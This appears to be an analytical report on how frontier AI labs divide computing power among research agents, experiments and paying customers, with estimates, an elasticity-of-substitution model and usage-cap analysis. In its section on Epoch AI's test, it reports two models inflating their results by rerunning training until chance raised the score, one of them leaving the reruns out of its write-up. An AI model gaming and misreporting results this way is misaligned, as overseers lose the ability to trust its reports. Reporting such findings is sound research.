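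The agents' work is mostly technical. OpenAI sorted their tokens using a list of research tasks from Ho (2026), *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. It found that code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and had grown since. Technical help and monitoring of training runs had also grown substantially, while high-level planning remained a tiny fraction. In a separate study of Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI found that median token output in its research department rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026.

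Anthropic has given fewer figures publicly. Clark (2026), one of the company's co-founders, wrote in *Import AI 455* in May that AI could already automate a major component of AI R&D, because engineers increasingly let it write the code, the tests and the checks. In June, Anthropic said humans made a single-digit percentage of "directional decisions", according to The Decoder. That percentage doesn't measure how many chips the agents used, and it depends heavily on what counts as a decision.

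### OpenAI's automated research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI publicly set goals of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. S5 Labs' *OpenAI's Path to Autonomous AI Researchers* (2026), a secondary account, puts the rough scale of the first goal at "hundreds of thousands of GPUs". That would be a large part of any lab's fleet, but it is unclear whether the number covered only the agents or also the experiments they would run.

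In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal, but it didn't give a number of GPUs. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI judged this by its own metrics.

OpenAI's own success rates suggest a generous reading of the definition. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. The rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Tasks lasting several days are presumably harder. The rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models. Agents do better with human help, which the phrase "under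 human direction" allows. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded in the six months before OpenAI's September report involved at least one human intervention.

### Anthropic's plan to close the loop

Anthropic has told investors that it intends to automate AI development. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) identifies the core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI builds the next AI. He says Anthropic also claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

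A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its successors. He said this was starting to happen at Anthropic too, and he argued for slowing the pace of capability improvements. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as saying that Anthropic will not slow down alone, though it will admit outside evaluators.

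These statements show a strong motive to give agents more compute, but they don't specify how much agents get. A share-sale filing has to warn investors about ways the business could fail, such as falling behind in automation. The filing's huge compute commitments don't reveal the agents' share either, because the same chips could serve customers.

### An estimate of the chips that agents occupy

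A rough estimate needs only three numbers:

chips occupied = agents running at once × tokens per agent-hour ÷ tokens per chip-hour

The most detailed public example of tokens used per agent-hour comes from Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer who ran 100 Codex agents for 30 days. They used 603 billion tokens in 7.6 million requests, according to daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens*. If the agents never stopped, each used 8.4 million tokens an hour. A request averaged about 79,000 tokens, so most of the total was probably text from earlier steps that the agents sent again. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* puts the bill at about $13,000 per agent, which works out at $18 an hour. Turning off a faster, more expensive mode would have reduced that to about $4.

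The number of tokens a chip processes in an hour depends on the model. Epoch AI's calculation of world capacity for Kimi K2.6 implies about 65 million tokens per H100-equivalent hour for requests of 25,000 tokens and 27 million for requests of 128,000. These figures count both input and output and assume that each request produces 1,000 tokens. The best models at frontier labs are probably larger and slower, so this estimate uses 10 million. At the price Steinberger would have paid without the fast mode, 10 million tokens sell for about $5, more than twice the cost of a chip-hour at $2.

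The number of agents is the least certain input. If a lab has 2,000 researchers and each keeps five agents running around the clock, about five times OpenAI's ratio in August, the lab runs 10,000 agents. At Steinberger's rate, rounded up to 10 million tokens an hour, each agent occupies one chip, so the agents use 10,000 chips, or 1% of a fleet of a million H100-equivalents.

The table shows what happens when one input changes tenfold and the others stay the same. All the values are illustrative.

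| Input | Base value | Ten times lower | Ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents running at once | 10,000 | 1,000 chips (0.1%) | 100,000 chips (10%) |
| Tokens per agent-hour | 10 million | 1,000 chips (0.1%) | 100,000 chips (10%) |
| Tokens per chip-hour | 10 million | 100,000 chips (10%) | 1,000 chips (0.1%) |

Because the inputs multiply, errors in two of them could put the answer anywhere from 0.01% to 100% of the fleet. The choice of model matters as much as the number of agents. Epoch AI's upper bound of nearly two billion agents worldwide, summarized in *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026), assumes that they run on cheap models. Mink cites a figure of roughly 20% extra inference for safety monitoring of agents, which would raise the base case to 12,000 chips.

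In August, the top tenth of OpenAI's research organization each used at least $7,000 a day of agent computing at customer prices, and the next 40% each used at least $600. That puts the average across the organization at $940 or more. Assuming 2,000 people, the total was at least $1.9 million a day, or 1.4% of the $137 million a day that OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026 ($50 billion for the year). If the top tenth averaged $20,000 instead of $7,000, the share would be 3.3%. Chips probably cost OpenAI well under what it charges customers, so the agents' true share of its compute was lower, perhaps by half.

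This check suggests that an estimate of one chip per agent is too low for OpenAI. Spending $940 over 24.8 agent-hours works out to $38 an hour, twice what Steinberger paid in the fast mode. If half of that pays for chips at $2 an hour, each agent uses nine or ten chips. Researchers may be using more expensive models than Steinberger did, or agents that start many other agents.

The share has probably risen since August. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported in November that top OpenAI researchers were using up to $23,000 of agent compute a day. If these are roughly the same researchers as in the $7,000 figure, their use had about tripled in three months. If it had doubled every month, it would have grown eightfold, so growth may have slowed. Tripling the August shares gives about 4% to 10% of R&D compute at customer prices, which is still a small part.

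A single project, even one with a famous result, can use a very small part of a lab's compute. In September Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). If fifty agents had used ten chips each, they would have occupied 500 chips, or 0.05% of a fleet of a million. At Steinberger's rate of $13,000 per agent per month, the proof would have cost about $240,000.

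### The experiments that agents launch

These estimates count only the inference that runs the agents. They leave out the trial answers generated in reinforcement learning and the experiments that agents start, which may use far more compute than the agents themselves.

How much agents cost relative to their experiments depends on the size of the experiments. Vals AI, which tests models, gave agents one H100 chip for 24 hours to develop a better way of compressing text. Running the agents cost between $113 and $455 in the listed results, while the H100 would have cost about $48 at $2 an hour, so the agents cost two to nine times as much as their experiments. Frontier research often needs far more than one chip. At the same price, a test on 1,000 chips for a day costs $48,000, roughly fifty times as much as running one agent for a day at $38 an hour.

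A lab can therefore run many more agents than it can supply with large experiments. Suppose that 600,000 chips in a fleet of a million go to R&D and that each agent needs one chip. With 10,000 agents, 590,000 chips are left, or 59 per agent. With 100,000 agents, 500,000 are left, or five per agent. Training runs and experiments started by people would use some of the remaining chips.

Researchers seem to find uses for spare chips easily. On August 7 OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its newest model, after early evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the next week, the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop, so most of the chips moved to other research experiments. OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a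 record in August. Agents may have helped, but the company notes that its compute had also grown a lot.

### Whether agents can replace experiments

If more agents can make up for a shortage of experiments, a lab should move chips from experiments to agents as the agents improve. If they can't, extra agents will soon be waiting for chips. Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

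F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here F is effective research effort, K is compute for experiments, L is labour from people and agents, and γ sets the weight on compute. The elasticity σ measures how easily one input replaces the other. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing without extra compute.

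The difference becomes very large when labour is abundant. With equal weights, compute fixed at 1 and σ at 2, raising labour from 1 to 10 raises research effort from 1 to 4.3, and raising labour to 100 raises effort to 30. With σ at 0.5, the same increases raise effort to only 1.8 and 1.98, and effort can never exceed 2 however many agents the lab adds.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and a company that can easily replace staff with compute should respond by using much more compute per employee. Compute per employee rose by about 2.6% for every 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute. This gives a first estimate for σ of 2.58, which makes compute and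 staff strong substitutes.

The second model measures compute by the number of large experiments it can run. As a lab's best models grow, an experiment near their scale needs more compute, so a lab with more research compute may not be able to run more experiments. The resulting estimate is σ = −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that adding agents without adding experiments achieves almost nothing.

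The data are too limited to show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff numbers include people who don't do research. The weakest input is research compute. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for it, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed, because a fixed ratio also fixes the number of large experiments a lab can run. The assumption also means that once the second model controls for training compute, the ratio of compute to staff varies only with headcount. Its estimate of σ therefore mostly reflects how hiring responded to prices.

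A separate problem with the first model is that compute per employee might have soared even if prices had not changed, because labs were raising more money and building larger models throughout the period. Both models also assume that AI contributed no research labour before 2025. Agents could now change the relationship by designing better small experiments and predicting from them what would happen at full scale. The second model allows for such predictions but assumes that researchers don't get better at making them. If agents improve those predictions, each chip yields more useful results and the limit on research effort rises.

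In Whitfill and Wu's model, σ affects whether progress can accelerate without limit once AI can do everything a human researcher does, assuming the supply of chips stays fixed. If σ is below 1, this can happen only if each discovery makes the next one easier, which they consider fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, it can happen even if discoveries get harder, as long as the difficulty doesn't rise too quickly. Very large amounts of labour may also be hard to use, because some steps have to wait for others. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a July 2026 report arguing that this could delay an extreme acceleration even after AI has automated R&D.

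How far agents' labour can substitute for compute probably differs by task. An agent that finds a bug before a run starts saves the computing time the failed run would have wasted, so its labour directly replaces compute. An agent with an idea about training very large models still has to test it on many chips. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks diminish, as a model that treats labour and compute as complements would predict.

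### What the compute buys

Epoch AI tested whether agents with a generous supply of chips could make a discovery of their own. It gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and asked them to invent a technique for the later stages of training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch compared their work with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had access to the internet.

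On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it also slowed training, and at similar training times it achieved only 15%. Even that seems to have come from techniques Sol had already learned. Fable 5 reached 2%, which is no real improvement, according to the full report (Owen, 2026).

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out of the write-up.

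The experiments take 3,000 GPU-hours per model, which costs $6,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. A fleet of a million H100s provides that much computing in 11 seconds, so a lab could easily pay for thousands of attempts but would struggle to check them. If agents exaggerate their results, a person has to examine each one, so running more agents requires more reviewers.

Epoch also tested newer models whose training data probably covered SDPO. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the method from memory, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several failed experiments. The models therefore had difficulty implementing a known idea, which is a separate weakness from failing to come up with one. The test covers only one invention, and a lab's own researchers can give agents better tools and direction than Epoch did.

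Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, reached a similar result using a different method. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of compute, then asked the papers' authors to grade the agents' work. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

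This fits OpenAI's picture of agents that write code and watch over training runs while people choose what to study. Such work can still speed up research a great deal if engineering is the bottleneck, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it has. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), from the AI evaluation group METR, examined long-running records for seven optimization problems, including the time needed to train a small language model, and found no clear acceleration by August. METR could use only public records, and frontier labs keep many of their training improvements secret, so the faster progress that Amodei describes could be happening without appearing in such data.

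## How companies decide between research and customers

Frontier labs divide computing power between research and customers in stages. A lab contracts for capacity years ahead, its leaders divide it into budgets for teams, and managers then move chips between projects from week to week.

### Contracts, budgets and weekly changes

AI companies sign contracts for computing power well before they use it because data centres take years to build. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2026 that the company plans its infrastructure two to three years ahead, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens*. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders have since committed nearly $50 billion to the programme, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing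 bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Anthropic agreed to lease more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs for five years. The cloud company Fluidstack rents the buildings, and its lease at one of the five sites runs for an initial ten years.

A lab can postpone part of the decision. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic secures the buildings early for the data centres it plans to lease for itself, but commits to chips only when its needs are "more certain". It also rents some chips at short notice, at a higher price.

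Once a lab knows roughly how many chips it will have, its leaders divide them up. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in a 2025 podcast interview that senior leaders at the company decide how to split computing power between research and products, and the heads of research then divide their share among projects. He called the process "pain and suffering".

Companies can shift computing power quickly within these budgets. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026, it reassigned most of the freed chips within a week to other research, not to customers.

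Leaders can change the split more easily by assigning new chips than by moving existing ones. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Suppose a lab has a million chips, uses 600,000 of them for research, and expands its fleet fourfold a year. In three months it adds about 414,000 chips. If they all go to customers, research's share falls from 60% to 42%, even though research keeps its 600,000 chips.

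### The value of the last chip-hour

Economics has a simple rule for dividing a scarce resource between two uses: the last unit should be worth the same in both. Suppose a lab has C chip-hours and gives R of them to research and S to customers, so that R + S = C. Let V(R) be the dollar value the lab gets from research and W(S) the value it gets from customers. The total is highest when

V′(R) = W′(S)

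The prime marks marginal value, the value added by the last chip-hour. If the last chip-hour is worth $6 with customers and $4 in research, moving one from research to customers gains the lab $2. As the lab moves more chip-hours, it serves customers who will pay less and gives up better experiments, so the gap closes.

Marginal value can be very different from average value, which is total value divided by total chip-hours. A lab with ten equal blocks of chips might earn $60 million from the first block it gives to customers, and $30 million, $15 million and $8 million from the next three, because it serves the best-paying customers first. The first research block might be worth $24 million, and each further one $2 million less. The best division is then three blocks for customers and seven for research, because moving a fourth block to customers would earn $8 million but take away research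 worth $12 million. With this division, the customer blocks earn an average of $35 million each, while the research blocks are worth an average of $18 million.

A lab that can rent more chips should do so until another chip-hour is worth no more than its rental price, whether it is used for research or for customers. A lab should rent out chips that are worth less to it than the market price.

### A worked example from Anthropic

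Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, and less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill went to serving customers, on the estimate that Downing reported. Taking exactly a third gives the lowest possible ratio:

$16.3 billion ÷ ($8.9 billion ÷ 3) = $5.50 of revenue per dollar of serving compute

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of revenue for the tokens Anthropic served at $2.4 billion. That is 27% of the compute bill, which fits the estimate, and it raises the ratio to $6.80. Kahn also gives $9.7 billion as the cost of computing for research, but this is more than Anthropic's whole compute bill, so it is probably the company's total R&D expense, including pay.

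The $5.50 is an average, but the rule depends on what the next dollar would have earned. The average therefore doesn't show that Anthropic should have moved chips from research to customers, even though research brought in no revenue directly in those six months.

### Why research still gets most of the compute

Anthropic's quarterly results give a rough idea of that marginal figure. The table combines revenue and compute expense, in billions of dollars, from Sacra and Cape Fear Advisors. The compute column includes spending on research, and the last two columns are calculated from the others.

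| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute expense | Revenue per dollar of compute | Added revenue per added dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.73 | 3.39 | $1.40 | – |
| Second | 11.56 | 5.56 | $2.08 | $3.14 |
| Third | 16.96 | 9.86 | $1.72 | $1.26 |

The return on added compute fell by more than half between the second and third quarters. Part of the fall came from higher costs and lower prices rather than weaker demand. Anthropic paid extra for short-term chips and estimates that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million. If only a third of the added compute served customers, each added dollar spent on serving them brought in $3.77. Some of the new revenue must also have come from better software rather than more chips, so the marginal return on serving customers was probably below the average but still well above a dollar. Average returns alone can't explain why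 research gets so much compute.

Demand may limit how many chips are worth reserving for customers, since a reserved chip earns nothing when no customer needs it. Anthropic usually had enough demand in the period that Axios' *AI's compute wars* describes, when paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. Even then, extra chips don't always bring in extra money. A subscriber who pays $20 a month still pays $20 after getting a higher limit, so the lab gains only if the higher limit persuades people to join or stay. Extra chips are worth more when they serve businesses that pay by the token. Those businesses provided 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions provided the other 21%.

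Research brings in revenue later, when a better model attracts more use or sells at higher prices. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earned $5.65 billion a month. If its next model would raise sales by 20%, and an extra $1 billion of research compute would bring the release forward by a month, the research would add $1.13 billion in revenue. That is $1.13 for each dollar spent, close to the $1.26 in the table. If the model would raise sales by 50%, the same month would be worth $2.83 billion. Both percentages are invented, and Anthropic can only guess the true figure before it has trained the model.

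The return on research could also be rising. According to Rijo, Anthropic's amended filing includes a new warning that the company may "imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress. If AI agents make each experiment more productive, an hour of chip time spent on research is worth more than it was a year ago, provided that the lab has enough chips to run the experiments.

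Competition makes the choice between research and customers riskier because customers can leave. Many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their use or cancel with little or no notice, and its five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Sacra describes companies that use both Anthropic and OpenAI and shift work between them as new models come out. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter largely to models that compared poorly with OpenAI's, though he also mentions claims that use dips in the summer. If he is right, a lab that takes chips from research to serve more customers could soon lose customers because its models have fallen behind.

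Part of the return on research is revenue taken from competitors, so each lab has a reason to spend more on research when the others do, even if customers would gain little from it. But neglecting customers also helps competitors. When Anthropic capped use during peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits, according to Axios.

Future revenue and competition between labs explain research's large share of computing power better than a shortage of customer demand does. These explanations are also harder to check, because a lab can justify almost any amount of research by assuming that its next model will be valuable enough. The same computing power can also serve both customers and research. *License to Chase the AI Frontier*, an article in the investor's newsletter MBI Deep Dives, reports that Meta was willing to give away its coding model Muse Spark 1.2 to users who shared their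 data. Chips that serve those users earn no money but produce data for research.

### How easily chips move between uses

Labs can move some chips between research and customer use within minutes but can't move others at all, although the marginal-value rule assumes that they can move any chip.

The type of chip matters because programmers tune their code to the hardware. Forlini quotes Anthropic as saying that its software for assigning work to its four kinds of chip took "years of significant investment". A lab without such software would have to rewrite and test its code before moving work from one type of chip to another.

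Memory can be a stricter limit than arithmetic speed. To serve a large model, a group of chips must hold all the model's weights and the stored results for every current user. Older chips with little memory may therefore be a poor choice for serving a lab's largest model but still work well for small experiments. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes an estimate that the high-bandwidth memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on frontier models.

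A large training run needs many thousands of chips with fast connections between them, usually on one site or a few neighbouring ones. A customer's request needs only enough chips to hold the model, often a single rack. A lab can therefore use a training site to serve customers fairly easily once it has installed the serving software, but it can't combine racks in several different countries into one efficient training cluster.

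Contracts can prevent a lab from moving chips between research and customers. This may be true of the chips that cloud companies use to sell the lab's models. Anthropic warns investors that its suppliers, which make competing AI products, could "prioritize their own compute needs".

The best opportunity for sharing chips comes from the difference in how soon customers and researchers need results. A person using a chatbot expects an answer to start within seconds, so the lab must have enough chips for the busiest hour, but an experiment can wait until midnight. Suppose a lab with a million chips reserves 300,000 to cover peak customer demand, and the average load over a day is 60% of the peak. The idle 40% is equivalent to 120,000 chips running around the clock. If the lab could use all of that idle time for research, it would have the equivalent of 820,000 research chips instead of 700,000,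 an increase of 17%.

The real gain would be smaller. Engineers need some spare chips for surges, and switching a chip between jobs takes time. Customers in other time zones and agents that work overnight also fill some of the quiet hours. Short experiments, evaluations and the trial answers for reinforcement learning suit the quiet hours best, because software can stop and restart them. A final training run that uses thousands of synchronized chips can't easily give up a third of them every morning.

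### Training around peak hours

A single unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs. Axios doesn't explain how much training moves, what kind, or how the schedule saves money. On a fixed contract, moving a job to the night doesn't change the bill, so Anthropic probably saves money by needing fewer chips in total.

Lennart Heim, who studies policy on computing power, told ChinaTalk, a newsletter about technology and China, that research and customers compete for chips inside the companies. He wondered whether labs run experiments at night, when fewer people use ChatGPT. A reader objected in the comments that the top labs can't shift computing power between research and customers so easily. The reader said each research team gets a computing budget in advance and queues enough experiments to use nearly all of it.

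The reader gave no source, so the comment is weak evidence by itself, but it fits OpenAI's handling of the Astra chips, most of which stayed in research. The two accounts are compatible. A lab can guarantee each team a monthly number of chip-hours and still schedule many of those hours at night. It can also keep budgets fixed for a quarter, then change the split by how it assigns the next delivery of chips. The objection applies to sudden transfers of chips from researchers to customers. It doesn't show that the two groups stop competing when leaders set the next budget.

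If research queues are always full, a team that loses chips has to drop or delay its least promising experiments. Under the marginal-value rule, the lab should compare the value of those experiments with the extra revenue from using those chips to serve customers.

### Noam Shazeer's team at Google

Researchers notice when they lose chips. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, Wall Street Journal, 2026) reports that less than two years later he sent one of his teams a note saying that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. Shortly afterwards he left for OpenAI. *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (Axios, 2026) reports that he announced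 the move in June 2026, the same week that another prominent DeepMind researcher, the Nobel laureate John Jumper, said he was going to Anthropic.

The Journal's account gives the order of events but doesn't establish that the cut made Shazeer leave. And because the chips went to another project, the dispute may have been between two groups of researchers rather than between research and customers. Still, a comparison of chip-hours would leave out the risk of losing a researcher. If someone worth billions of dollars to the company might leave over an allocation, giving them the chips is worth more than the results of their experiments alone.

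### Allocation inside the parent companies

Pichai said that Google gives DeepMind's frontier research first claim on computing capacity, even though this can limit near-term sales at Google Cloud, according to EconoTimes. Cloud customers are therefore more likely to wait when capacity is short, although the cloud business uses about half of Google's machine-learning compute. Google Cloud's revenue still grew 82% in a year, to $24.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

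Google limited Meta's use of its Gemini models when demand exceeded capacity, according to *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026). Google also agreed to rent about 110,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, according to *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (Tech Times, 2026).

That comes to about $30 billion over 33 months, or $11.50 per chip-hour. If the chips are similar to Nvidia's GB200, the price is about $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour, more than double the $2 typical of older contracts. The fee may include other services, but it still suggests that Google expects an additional chip-hour to be worth considerably more than it costs to run one of its own chips for an hour.

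Microsoft has no leading AI model of its own, and much of its computing capacity goes to companies that have one. MBI Deep Dives found that OpenAI provided $24.1 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the 2026 financial year. If all of that came through Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, it made up nearly a quarter of Azure's revenue. But Microsoft also keeps some chips for its own products and researchers. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts in January 2026 that Azure would have grown by more than 40% in the latest quarter if it had received all the newly installed GPUs.

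Meta has no large cloud business, so it mainly divides its chips between its AI lab and the systems that run its apps and advertising. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that other companies were offering to rent Meta's compute at "a significant premium over what we paid for it". When the lab keeps a chip, Meta now gives up rent that would exceed the chip's cost in its accounts.

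MBI Deep Dives argues that investors prefer predictable income from renting out computing power, since nobody can predict the return on being the second- or third-best model developer. It suggests that founders with voting control, such as Zuckerberg, are freer to choose research anyway. This is an investor's opinion based on a handful of companies, and the newsletter's author would also choose to pursue frontier models.

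SpaceX has gone furthest in favoring customers. Its share-sale filing, which Willison (2026) quoted in May, describes using the same computing resources for its own models, such as Grok 5, and for outside customers. In the third quarter its largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid it $5.0 billion, or 34.5% of its revenue. By late November, after Google had also begun renting, the two customers provided more than half of SpaceX's revenue, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had sidelined internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine. He warned that renting out chips might be more profitable than developing new AI capabilities, and told engineers that they could be fired for wasting GPUs.

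A company following the marginal-value rule would do much the same, renting out a chip-hour when competitors will pay more for it than the company's own researchers can make from it. But the company risks overlooking what that research might have been worth later, and the future value of research is the main reason Anthropic and Google are paying for the chips.

### Amodei's argument against buying too much

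A lab short of chips could avoid many of these choices by signing larger compute contracts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that this is dangerous because there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much compute. If demand falls short of the forecast, the payments could bankrupt the company. Axios reports that he has signalled he would rather lose some customers in the short term than take that risk.

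A lab that buys too little computing power can usually rent more at a premium, as Anthropic did in the third quarter. A lab that buys too much can try to rent out the surplus, but if demand for AI has fallen across the industry, other companies will be doing the same, and prices will be low when the lab most needs the money.

Anthropic's commitments are an example of how much depends on the revenue forecast. The company expects to pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that revenue over the same period would be $81.7 billion if growth slows and $193.6 billion if it continues at the third quarter's pace. The committed payments would take 85% of revenue in the slower case and 36% in the faster one, compared with the 58% that compute took in the third quarter. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit, so one bad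 year would not bankrupt it. The larger danger comes later, because most of its $895.4 billion in commitments falls due after that year.

Such commitments are hard to reconcile with a simple fear of buying too much. Part of the explanation is that Anthropic's revenue has grown enormously and other companies have taken on some of the risk. Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPUs, guarantees $30 billion of the debt behind Anthropic's five-year lease and could reportedly lose up to $29 billion. Epoch AI notes that lenders without this guarantee charged 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for most of the guaranteed debt, though those lenders are also the last to be repaid. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments also either depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance, or let one side end the deal.

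A lab that rents chips on a long contract owes the rent whether or not the chips are in use, so an extra hour of use costs it very little. Running any experiment with a useful result is then better than leaving a chip idle, and research can absorb capacity that customers don't want. The share of a lab's computing that goes to research could therefore rise after a disappointing quarter, even if the lab never decided to favour research.

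A lab that is running out of cash may have to serve customers even when research would be worth more in the long run, because customers pay this month and a new model might not earn money until next year. The need for cash also gives the lab a reason to lock customers into long contracts. Anthropic offers businesses lower token prices in return for minimum spending over several years, according to Kahn, but at the end of September its contracted future revenue was $13.8 billion, less than 2% of its commitments for compute.

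Anthropic's rental from SpaceX is more flexible. The two agreements cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and either company can end them with 90 days' notice once their initial periods expire in January and March 2027. Cape Fear Advisors expects this to be the first capacity Anthropic gives up when cheaper chips arrive. If SpaceX ends the agreements before cheaper chips arrive, Anthropic will have about three months to find replacements or decide whether its researchers or its customers lose computing power.

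## How customers are rationed through usage limits and prices

Customers can see a frontier lab's usage limits and prices, but not how it budgets its chips. When limits drop or prices rise, many suspect the company is saving computing power for its own researchers. They may sometimes be right, but labs also tighten limits when demand jumps, new chips arrive late or a new model costs more to run.

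### Caps by the minute, the session and the week

Developers' software sends requests to a model through an application programming interface, or API. A lab usually caps how many requests or tokens each developer can send per minute. Token caps follow chip use more closely than request caps, because one request may contain a short question and another a whole program. A per-minute cap mainly prevents sudden bursts, so the lab can keep fewer chips in reserve, and it hardly reduces what a patient customer can do in a day. In May 2026 Anthropic raised its per-minute token caps 16-fold for input and tenfold for output in its first tier of API customers, going by the percentages in 9to5Google's *Claude Code is getting higher usage limits, doubled for most users*.

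Subscribers to a chatbot or coding agent face caps over longer periods. Anthropic gives most of them an allowance that renews every five hours, and since August 28, 2025 it has also set a weekly cap. A weekly cap can limit nonstop use without affecting people who work normal hours. A week contains 33 five-hour periods, so an agent that never stops could use 33 full allowances, while a person working 40 hours would use about eight. If the weekly cap were 15 allowances, the agent's use would fall by more than half and the person's would not change.

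Anthropic's reasons for the weekly cap included agents running around the clock, account sharing and people reselling access. It gave these reasons in an email to subscribers, which tankenmate (2025) reposted on the forum Hacker News in *Anthropic introduces new weekly limits for paid subs*. Anthropic expected the cap to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. It estimated that subscribers could still use Claude Sonnet 4 for 40 to 80 hours a week, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August*, and it set a separate cap for Opus 4.

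Five-hour caps smooth out demand, but this smoothing matters less for the customers who pay the most. OpenAI's *How banked Codex resets work* lists only a weekly allowance for the Pro plans. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026), Anthropic dropped the five-hour cap in October 2026 for verified accounts on Ultra, its $200 plan, but kept the weekly cap.

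Capping use at peak hours reduces the number of chips a lab needs for customers, because the lab must have enough to serve them at the busiest time. Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* doubled five-hour allowances outside the weekday hours of 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. Eastern time from March 13 to 28. That spring the company also lowered allowances at peak times. If a lab reserves 300,000 chips for its busiest hour, cutting peak use by a tenth frees 30,000 of them all day. Those chips stay free even if customers move all of the lost use to the night, as long as night use stays below the new peak.

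### Smaller models, closed sign-ups and faster service

A lab can also keep serving customers with a smaller model. When subscribers reach the cap on Google's biggest models, the Gemini app moves them to smaller ones, as Google (2026) announced at its developer conference in May. Since October 9, people without a subscription have had access only to Flash-Lite, the lightest of the three models listed in Google's *Changes to Gemini model access and limits*.

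A lab can save chips by moving its free users to a smaller model. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that OpenAI spent 40–50% of its inference budget on free users in 2025. If free users take half of the chips that serve customers, and the smaller model needs a fifth of the chip time of their current one, moving all of them frees 40% of those chips. The lab loses no existing subscription fees, though fewer people may go on to subscribe.

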